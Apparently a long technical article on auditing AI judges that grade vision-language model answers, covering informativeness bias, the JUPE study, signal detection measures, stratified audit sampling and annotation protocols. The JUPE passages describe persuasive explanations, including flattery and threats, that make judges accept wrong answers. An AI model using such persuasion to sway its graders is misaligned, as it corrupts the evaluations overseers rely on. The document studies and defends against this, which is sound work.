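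The text alone is a good guide to people's preferences because they usually prefer the more informative answer, the one with more explanation, facts or context. The researchers had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image, and people had preferred that answer in 68% of the pairs on this benchmark. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where they had preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of the pairs where they had preferred the plainer one, compared with about 50% for guessing.

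The study measures informativeness bias as the difference between the two figures, which is 59.0 points. Length explains only part of this difference, which was still 44.6 points among pairs of nearly equal length.

GPT-4o both labelled the answers and judged them, which could inflate its own gap. But the other judges worked with the same labels, and the gap was 60.2 points for LLaVA-1.6-34B and 40.6 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. A more serious limitation is that people may sometimes have preferred the plainer answer because it was shorter or clearer rather than more correct, so a judge that disagreed with them did not necessarily accept a false claim.

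The researchers' remedy, BIRCH, has the judge first correct or remove any claims in the two answers that the image doesn't support. The judge then merges the results into one text and compares the original answers with it. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points across eight models and two benchmarks. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. On the pairs where people preferred the plainer answer, it rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still worse than guessing. In a timing test with one model, BIRCH roughly doubled the time per judgement.

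A simpler remedy is to have the judge answer the question itself and use its answer as the reference. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on those pairs to 31.8% but lowered it on the others from 85.3% to 80.7%, and overall accuracy fell slightly. The judge began rejecting valid details because its own answer did not mention them.

These pairwise figures are not wrong-acceptance rates. A judge that grades one answer at a time also seems to depend more on the image. Cai and colleagues tested 11 judges with the real image and with a blank one. With the real image, the judges rejected 42.6% of the incorrect answers and 25.9% of the correct ones, a difference of 16.7 points. With the blank image, they rejected 59.9% and 54.3%, a difference of only 5.6 points, so most of their ability to tell incorrect answers from correct ones came from the image.

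### Changing only the explanation

Models often explain their answers, and the judge may read the explanation too. Cai and colleagues built the JUPE benchmark to measure how these explanations affect the judge's verdict. It keeps the images, questions and answers fixed and changes only the explanation. The questions cover medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models hallucinate. Each of the 14 judges chooses one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The two "incorrect" verdicts count as a rejection and the two "correct" verdicts as an acceptance.

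GPT-5.4 mini produced the answers and wrote three kinds of supporting explanation, each 80 to 100 words long. The first was a plain justification written after the answer. The second was the chain of thought, the reasoning the model produced along with the answer. The third was a persuasive rewrite of that reasoning, using one of 41 techniques such as flattery, threats or appeals to authority.

There were also two controls. One was generic filler that sounded like analysis but mentioned nothing specific to the picture. The other was a mismatched explanation, taken from another question in the same subject area.

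The table shows averages over the 14 judges. The last column follows from the other two and the numbers of answers.

| Text shown with the answer | Rejected, of 96 incorrect answers | Rejected, of 84 correct answers | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 58% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 57% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 56% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% | 57% |
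| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% | 59% |
| Mismatched explanation | 74.5% | 54.0% | 61% |

All three supporting explanations made judges more lenient, and persuasive language did not add to this effect on average. The rejection rate for incorrect answers fell by 15.2 points with threats and by 14.4 points with densely presented information, although AI raters had placed these two techniques at opposite ends of a scale of persuasive rhetoric.

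The controls suggest that judges treated an explanation as evidence for an answer when the two matched. Mismatched explanations made judges much stricter, even when the answer was correct. Filler also made them slightly stricter, so extra text alone does not explain the effect.

When a judge had called an incorrect answer "definitely incorrect", the same judge accepted it 36–39% of the time after a supporting explanation was added. With filler instead, the judge accepted it 10% of the time, which gives an idea of how much verdicts vary even without a supporting explanation.

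Judges accept some wrong answers even to questions they can answer correctly. In a separate test with 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly when asked directly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to the same questions when no explanation was attached, and 77% when a persuasive one was. This resembles the text-following errors that Park and colleagues found, in a single-answer setting.

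Like an explanation, a visual hint can lead judges to accept more wrong answers. Cai and colleagues ran 12 judges on another set of 120 questions about objects in everyday photographs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The judges rejected 73.0% of the incorrect answers when those answers came with no explanation, and 57.5% when they came with a plain justification. When a red box also marked the object that the answer named, they rejected 50.3%. The box marked the named object accurately, but that object was the wrong answer.

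### Separating leniency from ability

A judge could accept more wrong answers because it has become worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, or because it has become more lenient with both. Signal detection theory measures these changes separately.

Suppose a judge forms an impression of how convincing each answer is and accepts those above a threshold. Correct answers are more convincing on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Signal detection theory describes them as two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, is the discriminability, d′ ("d prime"). The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. It is positive for a strict judge and negative for a lenient one.

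Both follow from the shares of incorrect and correct answers that the judge rejects, which are the specificity q0 and 1 − q1:

d′ = z(q0) − z(1 − q1)

c = ½ [z(q0) + z(1 − q1)]

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. For example, z(0.5) is 0, because half the area lies below the centre, and z(0.16) is about −1.

Take the judge Gemma 3-12B. Without an explanation, it rejected 45 of the 96 incorrect answers (46.9%) and 24 of the 84 correct ones (28.6%):

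d′ = −0.078 − (−0.566) = 0.49

c = ½ (−0.078 − 0.566) = −0.32

With plain justifications, it rejected 21 incorrect answers (21.9%) and 9 correct ones (10.7%):

d′ = −0.776 − (−1.242) = 0.47

c = ½ (−0.776 − 1.242) = −1.01

The grader's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones hardly changed, but its threshold for accepting an answer fell by about 0.7 standard deviations. As a result, it accepted 75 of the 96 incorrect answers instead of 51.

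Averaged over all 14 judges, the criterion similarly fell by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the type of explanation, while d′ rose by 0.04 to 0.09. The 95% intervals for the change in d′ include zero but are fairly wide. For plain justifications, the interval runs from −0.16 to +0.26, compared with a starting d′ of roughly 0.5, so the judges' ability could have changed moderately in either direction.

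Judging accuracy barely reflects such a shift. With the chain of thought, the average judge wrongly accepted about 13 more of the 96 incorrect answers but wrongly rejected about 10 fewer of the 84 correct ones, a net loss of three or four verdicts out of 180. The problem is even clearer with the mismatched explanations, which produced the highest accuracy in the table although the judges rejected more than half of the correct answers.

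On a benchmark where most answers are correct, agreement with human labels could even rise. Suppose that the average rates from JUPE applied to 1,000 answers with a true accuracy of 80%:

| | No explanation | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 72.9% | 84.9% |
| Verdicts that agree with human labels | 69.8% | 76.4% |
| Wrong acceptances | 115 | 143 |
| Wrong rejections | 186 | 94 |

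Someone who chose between these two set-ups by agreement alone would pick the one that accepts more wrong answers. The score would also rise by 12 points without any answer changing, which could favour models that explain their answers.

### Exceptions and attempted remedies

Two of the 14 judges did not become more lenient when answers came with explanations. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rejected 59 of the 96 incorrect answers when they had no explanation and 65 when they had a plain justification. Its criterion for marking an answer correct rose by about the same small amount with filler as with real explanations, so the content of the explanations made little difference.

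GPT-5.6 Luna went from 27 rejections to 37, and its d′ rose by 0.50. Filler raised d′ by 0.29, so much of the improvement may have come from having any explanation-like text in the prompt, though it is not clear why. On the everyday photographs, however, a plain justification lowered Luna's rejection of incorrect answers from 75.0% to 70.8%.

The eight open-source judges became about 20 points worse on average at rejecting incorrect answers. Four of the six proprietary judges lost between 4 and 13 points, the exceptions being Gemini 3.1 Pro and Luna. All the proprietary judges ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so they might do better with more reasoning. Reasoning before the verdict helped six of the open-source judges only a little. Explanations still raised their average rating of incorrect answers by 10 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 when they gave a verdict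 immediately.

The increase also depends on how the answer is presented to the judge. When Cai and colleagues merged the explanation and the answer into one response, the increase was 20 to 23 points. Many benchmarks grade a model's whole response in this form.

The researchers also tried adding one sentence to the instructions given to ten judges. Before the change, the judges rejected 40.2% of the incorrect answers when shown no explanation and 24.4% when shown a persuasive one. Asking them to be conservative about accepting answers raised the 24.4% to 30.4%, and asking them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them about the explanation or having them summarize it changed the average by less than a percentage point.

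The gain from the conservative instruction came mostly from two judges, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B, which each improved by more than 20 points. The other eight improved by about 2 points on average. Gemma 3-12B also began rejecting more correct answers, with the rate rising from 9.8% to 24.8%. Its d′ stayed at 0.64, so the instruction moved the threshold back up without making the judge any better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

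Removing the explanation before grading is simpler and restores the original rates, but these judges still accept about 60% of the incorrect answers.

### Judges that hold a reference answer

Cai and colleagues labeled JUPE's proposed answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with stored reference answers, first by rules and then, where the rules were inconclusive, with Qwen3-VL-32B as a text-only judge. The same model was also one of the 14 judges that worked without a reference, and in that role it rejected only 43.8% of the incorrect answers. The researchers therefore trusted it to compare two short texts, although it was poor at judging answers from the image.

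JUPE's rejection rates do not apply to a judge that has a reference answer, because it no longer has to solve the question itself. A judge that sees the image can still misread it, but the reference answer will often contradict the mistake.

The influence of an answer's text on the judge is more likely to carry over to grading with a reference answer. Cai and colleagues cite text-only studies in which persuasive language raised judges' scores for wrong solutions and fluent reasoning misled even strong judges. However, JUPE doesn't test judges with a reference answer, so it doesn't show how much an explanation can sway a judge that has one.

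Text-only judges can still miss errors in details that the reference doesn't mention. If the reference is "a bus" and the model answers "a bus with a broken headlight", the judge can confirm the bus but can't check the headlight. If the headlight is intact, the answer may count as wrong, depending on the grading standard. A judge applying a standard that counts it as wrong needs the image or a fuller reference.

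Some studies have measured reference-based judges on VLM answers, but they do not give specificity directly. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in VLMs, compares an AI judge with a rule-based program on questions whose reference answers have a fixed form. On 5.4% of all items, the judge accepted an answer that the program rejected, and on 1.0% it rejected an answer that the program accepted.

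The specificity this implies depends on how many answers were wrong. If a model gets half the questions right, 5.4% of all items would be about 11% of its incorrect answers. If it gets 80% right, the share would be 27%. Some of the 5.4% may also be correct answers that the judge rightly accepted and the program rejected, because rules tend to reject correct answers in unexpected wording.

*Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini as its judge and gives it the image as well as the reference. One of the researchers labelled 348 of the graded answers, about half accepted and half rejected, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with 98.3% of them. In the six disagreements, the judge had wrongly accepted three answers and wrongly rejected three.

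Three of about 174 accepted answers were wrong (1.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 5%). This percentage alone does not give the judge's specificity, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the sample's error rates among accepted and rejected answers both held for a model with a reported score of 76.6%, as in the running example, the specificity would be about 95%. At a reported score of 90%, it would be about 86%, because the judge would accept more wrong answers and correctly reject fewer.

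*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) gives no separate rate for wrong answers marked right, but it describes the judge's mistakes. Four people rated GPT-5-mini's grades for 250 VLM responses. Where they disagreed with its grades, the judge had mostly matched keywords superficially or been too lenient. The GPT-4o judge in *Clarify or Answer* was stricter. It rejected "the person on the left is the leader" for lack of visual proof, although people found the answer reasonable in context.

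The fuller breakdowns come from text-only tasks. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers and correctly rejected 27.1%. It therefore accepted 3.2% of the incorrect answers, a specificity of about 97%.

Other judges make more mistakes of this kind. On the English questions about chat histories, Shevtsova and colleagues found that 76.6% of DeepSeek-R1's errors about correctness came from accepting wrong answers. It wrongly rejected 11 answers, which implies that it wrongly accepted about 36. POLLUX, the stricter judge for the Russian questions, wrongly accepted about 21.

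Even with the reference answer, the best small judge in *SLMJury* agreed with the correct verdict only 89.55% of the time. Among the three best judges, 60–65% of mistakes were wrong acceptances, so roughly 6 or 7 of every 100 verdicts accepted a wrong answer. These judges also saw the tested model's full reasoning, which may have misled them even though they had the reference. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges tested in both formats did better when the prompt required a one-word verdict and told them to look only at the final answer. However, the one-word format also left the judges no room to reason themselves, so the comparison cannot show which change helped.

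## Choosing which answers people should re-grade

In the running example, 64 of the judge's 234 rejections are wrong, and so are 30 of its 766 acceptances. In a real evaluation, we would know only the total numbers of rejections and acceptances. To estimate how many of each are wrong, people re-grade some of the answers, called the audit sample. Estimating an error rate requires a random sample, though an evaluator can also learn a lot about a judge by reading through failures until a pattern emerges.

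### Drawing the sample

The procedure is ordinary stratified sampling, which means dividing the answers into groups (strata) and drawing at random from each.

1. Freeze everything that produced the verdicts. Save the model's answers, the reference answers, the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and every verdict. If the provider updates the judge halfway through, the audit mixes two judges.
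2. Split the answers by verdict. Answers without a readable verdict form a group of their own.
3. Subdivide the accepted and rejected answers where error rates probably differ, for instance by tested model, benchmark or answer type.
4. Draw at random from every group, without replacement, and save the random seed. If an answer turns out to be hard to label, keep it, because swapping it for an easier one biases the sample.
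5. Record how many answers each group contains and how many the draw took from it. The second number divided by the first is the sampling probability.
6. Weight each group's result by the group's share of the full set.

The groups can be based on unreliable information, because the random draw and the weights keep the estimate right on average. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence. The stated confidence of the models they tested was often badly calibrated, but simulated audits still recovered GPT-5.5's accuracy of 80.5% with almost no bias.

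Subdividing helps because a judge is rarely equally reliable on all questions and answers, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. For VLMs, it is probably best to split by benchmark first, since the share of wrong rejections in Ye and colleagues' results varied more by benchmark than by answer type.

Using too many groups can make the estimate worse. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which 100 labels covered 40 groups, and 30 of those groups received only two labels each. Halving the number of score bins reduced the error. Small groups also give imprecise estimates individually. If 200 labels are split evenly across six benchmarks and two verdicts, each group gets about 17. If 5 of 17 rejected answers on one benchmark turn out to be correct, the 95% interval for the share of that benchmark's rejected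 answers that are correct runs from 13% to 53%.

### Estimating the grader's share and the true accuracy

Suppose people re-grade 100 of the 234 rejected answers and find 27 correct. They also re-grade 100 of the 766 accepted answers and find 4 wrong.

The estimated grader's share of reported errors is 27/100, or 27%. The Wilson interval for a proportion p̂ from n labels is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

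with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 19% to 36%. This interval treats the 234 rejected answers as a sample of what the judge would reject on similar questions. For these 234 alone, people have already checked 43% of the group, so the interval narrows to roughly 21% to 34%.

The true accuracy needs both groups. Each re-graded acceptance stands for 7.66 answers and each re-graded rejection for 2.34, which gives

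766 × 0.96 + 234 × 0.27 = 735.4 + 63.2 = 798.5 correct answers,

or 79.9%. The variance of this estimate is the sum over the groups of

W² × (1 − n/N) × s²/n,

where W is the group's share of all answers, N its size, n the number of labels and s² the variance of the labels, p̂(1 − p̂)n/(n − 1). The factor 1 − n/N reaches zero when people have labelled the whole group. The accepted answers contribute 0.000198 and the rejected ones 0.000062. The standard error is the square root of the total, 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 76.7% to 83.0%.

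That is the uncertainty about these 1,000 answers. Evaluators often want to know how the model would do on all questions of this kind, and the choice of 1,000 questions adds uncertainty. Adding θ(1 − θ)/1,000, or 0.000161, to the variance raises the standard error to 2.1 points and widens the interval to about 75.8% to 83.9%. In *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls accuracy on the chosen questions benchmark accuracy and accuracy on all such questions generalized accuracy. It notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The added term assumes that the questions are independent, and the interval would usually be wider still if several questions were about the same image.

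Four wrong acceptances are very few to base an estimate on. The Wilson interval for 4 out of 100 is 1.6% to 9.8%, or 12 to 75 wrong acceptances among the 766. Finding five instead of four would lower the estimated true accuracy by 0.8 points and the estimated specificity from 85% to 82%. Choi and colleagues' bound on the error needs no assumption about the error rates, but for this sample it is about ±11 points, more than three times the ordinary margin.

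### What goes wrong when the selection is not random

Leaving out the sampling weights gives misleading estimates even when the sample is well chosen. Of the 200 re-graded answers, 123 are correct, so the unweighted estimate of true accuracy is 61.5%. The judge accepted 96 of those 123 and rejected 73 of the 77 incorrect ones, which gives an unweighted sensitivity of 78% and specificity of 95%. With the weights, the estimates are 92% for sensitivity and 85% for specificity. The judge is lenient but looks strict without the weights, because rejections make up half of the sample but less than a quarter of the full set.

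Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors mostly order a biopsy after an abnormal scan, so they seldom learn the true condition of patients with normal scans. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a hypothetical screening of 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of these have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 have cancer. Among biopsied patients only, the scan's sensitivity is 91% and its specificity 58%. Weighting back to all 500 gives 57% and 91%. (An abnormal scan corresponds to a rejection, so sensitivity in this example plays the part of the judge's specificity.)

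The weights cannot make up for a lack of data. In the same example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Auditors of a good judge face the same problem because it wrongly accepts few answers.

Checking only rejected answers is the extreme case. Suppose people re-grade all 234 and find the 64 correct ones. Without labels for accepted answers, the true accuracy could be anything from 6.4%, if every acceptance is wrong, to 83.0%, if every acceptance is right. An evaluator who only adds the 64 back to the score reports 83.0%, while an audit of both groups would typically get closer to the example's true accuracy of 80%.

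A sample chosen without regard to the judge's verdicts can also include too few accepted answers. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, a 2026 paper on combining language models, audits 60 text answers, twelve from each of five experimental conditions. The judge had accepted only 16 of them. People found that 10 of the 44 rejected answers were correct and that none of the 16 accepted answers was wrong. Finding no errors among 16 accepted answers is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 19% among accepted answers.

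Re-grading only the answers on which the judge reports low confidence overstates the judge's error rate, because those answers probably contain more of its mistakes. Suppose the judge rejects 234 answers, 84 with low confidence and 150 with high confidence, and that 42 of the low-confidence rejections and 22 of the high-confidence ones are wrong. Someone who checks only the low-confidence rejections will conclude that the judge caused 50% of the reported errors, when it caused 27%, and will miss the 22 high-confidence mistakes.

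Re-grading only the answers on which two judges disagree leaves a similar gap. It shows which judge is more often right when they differ, but not how often both make the same mistake. Confidence and disagreement are useful for grouping answers, provided that people also label a random sample of the confident and undisputed ones.

### How many labels a given precision takes

To estimate a share s to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, people need about

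n₀ = 1.96² × s(1 − s)/m²

labels. For a share of 27% and a margin of 5 points, that is 303. If only the N answers in the group matter, the number falls to n₀/(1 + n₀/N), which for the 234 rejected answers is about 132. A planner with no idea of the share can use 50%, which gives the largest requirement, 384 before the reduction.

The judge rejected only 234 answers in this run. Even if people re-grade all of them, the margin of error for similar questions in general will be wider than 5 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take a benchmark of about 1,300 questions.

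The true accuracy of these 1,000 answers takes fewer labels to estimate, because the verdicts already provide most of the information. If the labels are divided well between the two groups, a margin of 3 points takes about 210 labels and a margin of 2 points about 360. Choosing answers at random, regardless of verdict, would take roughly 410 and 610. When estimating accuracy on all questions of this kind, even labelling the entire run leaves a margin of 2.5 points, which only more questions can reduce.

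The grader's share is harder to estimate for strong models because the judge rejects few of their answers. Suppose a judge accepts 97% of 1,000 answers, and people check all 30 rejections and find that 15 were correct. The share in this run is exactly 50%, but the interval for similar questions is 33% to 67%. Estimating the share to within 5 percentage points would take 384 rejected answers, which would require about 12,800 questions at this rejection rate.

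The 30 rejections can change the score by at most 3 points, though. Most of the remaining uncertainty about a strong model's accuracy comes from its accepted answers. If people check 100 of the 970 accepted answers and find one wrong, the interval for the share wrongly accepted is 0.2% to 5.4%, or 2 to 53 answers.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Every label should go to the rejected answers if the goal is to estimate only the grader's share of reported errors. For estimating the true accuracy, the best division is Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to N√(p(1 − p)), its size times the standard deviation of its labels. In the example, this product is 766 × 0.196 = 150 for the accepted answers and 234 × 0.444 = 104 for the rejected ones, so 200 labels divide into 118 and 82.

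The table compares five ways of allocating 200 labels, assuming error rates of 4% and 27%. The standard errors are in percentage points and refer to these 1,000 answers.

| Accepted answers re-graded | Rejected answers re-graded | Standard error, true accuracy | Standard error, grader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 | 47 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| 118 | 82 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 150 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
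| 0 | 200 | no estimate | 1.2 |

The first row splits the answers in proportion to group size. An even split is a good default because it barely worsens the accuracy estimate and noticeably improves the estimate of the share. Someone who mainly wants to know which failures to fix can move towards a split of 50 and 150.

Dividing labels evenly among groups works badly when there are many groups of very different sizes. With 200 labels, Choi and colleagues' estimates of GPT-5.5's accuracy had a typical error of 4.56 points when each confidence group received the same number of labels, and 2.46 points when each received labels in proportion to its size. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so the even split was worse than no grouping. The best possible division had an error of 2.41 points. They saw the same overall pattern on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images.

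Neyman allocation depends on error rates that nobody knows before the audit. One substitute is to use the judge's own confidence and assign fewer labels to groups where that confidence is high. Liu and colleagues tried this on 19 systems that answer questions with cited evidence. Compared with sampling by group size, the mean squared error fell by 49.5% for one system and rose by 71.7% for another. For the second system, the judge gave the top group almost perfect scores, so the rule cut that group from 25 labels to 5, even though people had found only 77% of its answers to be properly supported.

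Other estimates of variability may work better. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) divides the sample among groups according to how much a substitute model's answers vary in meaning, which comes close to the best possible division. Its mean squared error was still only about 16% lower than with uniform sampling. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), unequal sampling saves the most when the judge predicts human ratings well in some groups and poorly in others, and the well-predicted groups are large.

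A small pilot audit can supply rough error rates, but *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites research in which noise from a small pilot made the resulting split of labels less efficient than an even split. Reusing the pilot labels in the final estimate is also a problem because they have already influenced how many labels each group receives. When Liu and colleagues pooled them in the ordinary way, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88.1–93.5% of the time. They recommend initially dividing labels in proportion to group size. For two verdict groups, error rates from an earlier audit of the same judge are also a reasonable guide, as long as the evaluator fixes the number of labels for each group before anyone labels an answer.

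### Letting earlier labels guide later ones

Adaptive methods update the selection throughout the audit. Two such methods appeared in 2026, one to correct individual verdicts and the other to estimate an average.

*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, June 2026) starts with a judge that picks the better of two text answers, and estimates the probability that a person would agree with each pick. To do this, it trains a small neural network on a few human-checked comparisons and extends their labels to similar ones. It then ranks the unchecked comparisons, favouring those that are uncertain, influential or unlike anything already checked, and sends the top ones to people. The cycle repeats until the estimates settle.

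The tests used data from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two collections of human preferences between chatbot answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with people on 63.9% of 2,949 coding comparisons. AURA raised this to 67.2% with about 101 labels, while four standard classifiers trained on 590 labels reached between 59.5% and 63.2%, below GPT-5.4 alone. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, AURA raised agreement from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 labels, while the classifiers reached at most 59.2% with 1,777.

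So AURA needed about a sixth of the labels, but its choice of comparisons explains little of its advantage. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the full method gained 3.3 points, and the same method with randomly chosen comparisons gained 2.8.

Zhang and colleagues prove that AURA's estimates converge under assumptions that include, roughly, that the changes shrink from round to round. They do not prove that the estimates converge to the right values, and they give no interval for the judge's error rate. AURA selects the top-ranked comparisons instead of drawing at random, so its labels have no sampling probabilities and an evaluator cannot weight them to represent the full set. An evaluator who uses AURA needs a separate random sample to estimate what share of reported errors come from the judge.

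The November method, AAELI, keeps the random draw. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, designed it for items that arrive one at a time. AAELI randomly selects items for people to label, using an audit probability for each item that is higher where human labels seem harder to predict and never falls below a fixed minimum. It weights each human label by the inverse of that probability and uses the AI judges' outputs to reduce the remaining noise.

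After every item, AAELI produces a new interval for the average human label. With at least 95% probability, all these intervals contain the true average, so people can check the result as often as they like and stop once it is precise enough. Ordinary 95% intervals lose their guarantee when people check them repeatedly. AAELI's guarantee holds no matter how biased the AI judges are, but it assumes error-free human labels and independent items from a source that does not change.

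The table gives the average number of labels needed for an interval 10 points wide. The competitor is the best of the other methods tested, all of which have the same kind of guarantee.

| Data | Quantity estimated | AAELI | Best competitor | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | average of a yes/no label | 620 | 734 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | agreement between an AI judge and people | 870 | 1,100 | 21% |
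| AllSides | average political leaning of news articles | 483 | 566 | 15% |
| Misinfo | share of headlines with misinformation | 616 | 742 | 17% |

Part of the saving comes from better estimation. When Gao and colleagues held the estimation method fixed in the simulation, adaptive selection needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform random selection to reach an interval 6 points wide. Selecting by the AI judges' uncertainty did about as well as uniform selection, and selecting by their disagreement did much worse.

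AAELI lets people stop labelling at any time, but this requires more labels. On Chatbot Arena, where the judge agreed with people about 62% of the time, a simple random sample with a size fixed in advance would need only about 360 labels for an ordinary interval of the same width, compared with 870 for AAELI. For a single finished run of 1,000 answers, a fixed sample from each verdict group is therefore the better choice. AAELI is more useful for a system that keeps producing answers, where people want to monitor the judge and stop labelling once they have enough evidence.

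## Labelling the sample and finding the cause of each disagreement

In the running example, annotators re-grade 100 answers that the judge rejected and 100 that it accepted. Later calculations treat their labels as the truth, so the labelling needs care. The annotators should also record why a verdict was wrong, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the judge misapplied a good reference answer, a better prompt or another judge may help. If the reference answer is wrong, someone has to correct it.

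### A labelling protocol

Every answer in the sample goes through the same steps:

1. The annotator sees the image and the question, writes down an answer and notes what in the image supports it.
2. The annotator then sees the model's answer and marks it correct, incorrect or undecidable under written rules.
3. Only now does the annotator see the reference answer and mark whether it is right and complete. Any change of mind about the model's answer goes in a separate field, which preserves the original label.
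4. Another annotator repeats these steps independently.
5. Where the two disagree, an expert in the subject decides and writes down the reason.

Labellers see the reference answer late because it can seem plausible to someone who has not yet looked for their own answer. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) used this order to relabel LVBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about long videos. Its 34 annotators each wrote an answer with evidence before seeing the reference answer. The relabelling changed the correct answer for 313 of 1,530 questions (20.5%) and excluded another 19 as unanswerable.

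Annotators should never see the judge's verdict or the name of the tested model. They should also see rejected and accepted answers in mixed order, because a batch of only rejections would reveal the verdict. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) took similar precautions when checking failures reported by an automated test. Two of nine graduate students labelled each case independently, and a third resolved disagreements. The students settled the expected answer before seeing the model's output and did not know the automated verdict.

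Having two annotators label each answer catches most slips. If each annotator mislabels 5% of answers and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 9.5% of answers (19 of the 200) and make the same mistake on only 0.25%. Real errors are less independent, since a blurred digit can mislead both annotators, so the expert should also check a few randomly chosen answers on which they agreed.

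The written rules must specify how much an answer may differ from the reference. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, gives an AI judge rules that would also suit human graders. Differences in wording, capitalization, units, separators and list order do not matter. An answer fails if its value differs, if its list has missing or extra items, or if it offers several guesses, even if one is correct.

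Annotators also need a rule for answers that are more or less specific than the reference. One option is to accept an answer with extra detail if the detail is true, reject it if the detail is false, and mark it undecidable if the image doesn't show which. A less specific answer can pass if it is as specific as the question requires. "Vegetables" would answer "What kind of food is this?" but not "Which vegetable is this?" The judge should follow the same rules as the annotators, or some of their disagreements will only reflect different standards.

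The "undecidable" label is for images that are too small or blurred, questions with two reasonable readings, and answers that depend on a definition nobody wrote down. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) needed such a label when they rechecked POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image. For instance, it was unclear whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear".

People apply this label very differently when they have no rule for its use. In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked two raters which of several computer-vision outputs was best on a named criterion, such as sharpness. One rater chose "cannot tell" on 0.8% of the 126 questions, and the other on 30.2%. It helps to require annotators to name the missing information or write out both readings.

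Undecidable answers should stay in the results. If 100 rejected answers turn out to be 24 correct, 70 incorrect and 6 undecidable, the grader's share of reported errors lies between 24% and 30%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) handled unsure labels this way in an audit of image-classification benchmarks. The main error rate ranged only from 60% to 63%, depending on whether the unsure labels were all counted as right or all as wrong.

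### Assigning each disputed answer to one cause

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit answers to text-only problems that graders had marked wrong. The physicists checked the problem and the reference solution first, and assessed the model's answer only if both were sound. This saves work, but it leaves open whether the model was right in the cases with a faulty reference. The grader's share of reported errors depends on that, so the sequence below checks the model's answer before the reference:

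1. Could the scoring program read the model's answer, the reference and the judge's verdict? If not, the cause is a parsing failure.
2. Does the question have a definite answer, given the image? If not, the question is ambiguous.
3. Is the model's answer correct under the written rules? If not, the model misanswered.
4. Does the reference, read under the same rules, allow the model's answer? If so, the judge misapplied a sound reference. If not, the reference is wrong or incomplete.

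This sequence applies to answers the judge rejected. If the judge accepted an answer that annotators mark incorrect, the annotators check whether the reference supports that answer. If it does, the reference caused the wrong verdict; otherwise, the judge did.

The table applies the sequence to five rejected answers. The airline example comes from Ye and colleagues, and the bus example is invented. The last three pair cases from Zhang with invented model answers.

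| Question | Reference | Model's answer | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What airline is this? | Airfrance | Air France | Judge misapplied a sound reference |
| What is the bus number? | 415 | 416 | Model misanswered |
| By what percentage did Amazon's return allowance change from 2016 to 2017? | 60.3% | −60.3% | Reference wrong: the allowance fell from 156 to 62 |
| What is the company's total debt? | A figure without leases | A figure with leases | Question ambiguous: the filing lists several kinds of debt |
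| A question whose answer should be a whole number | 21% | 21% | Parsing failure: the program cannot convert "21%" to a whole number |

MMLongBench-Doc contained six questions like the one in the last row, on which no answer could ever score.

Ambiguous questions can be hard to fix. Zhang first reworded the debt question to ask for "all debt plus all lease liabilities". That made it clear that leases counted, but not whether to include another $41 million of short-term borrowings disclosed in a note elsewhere in the filing. The final wording names the balance sheet lines.

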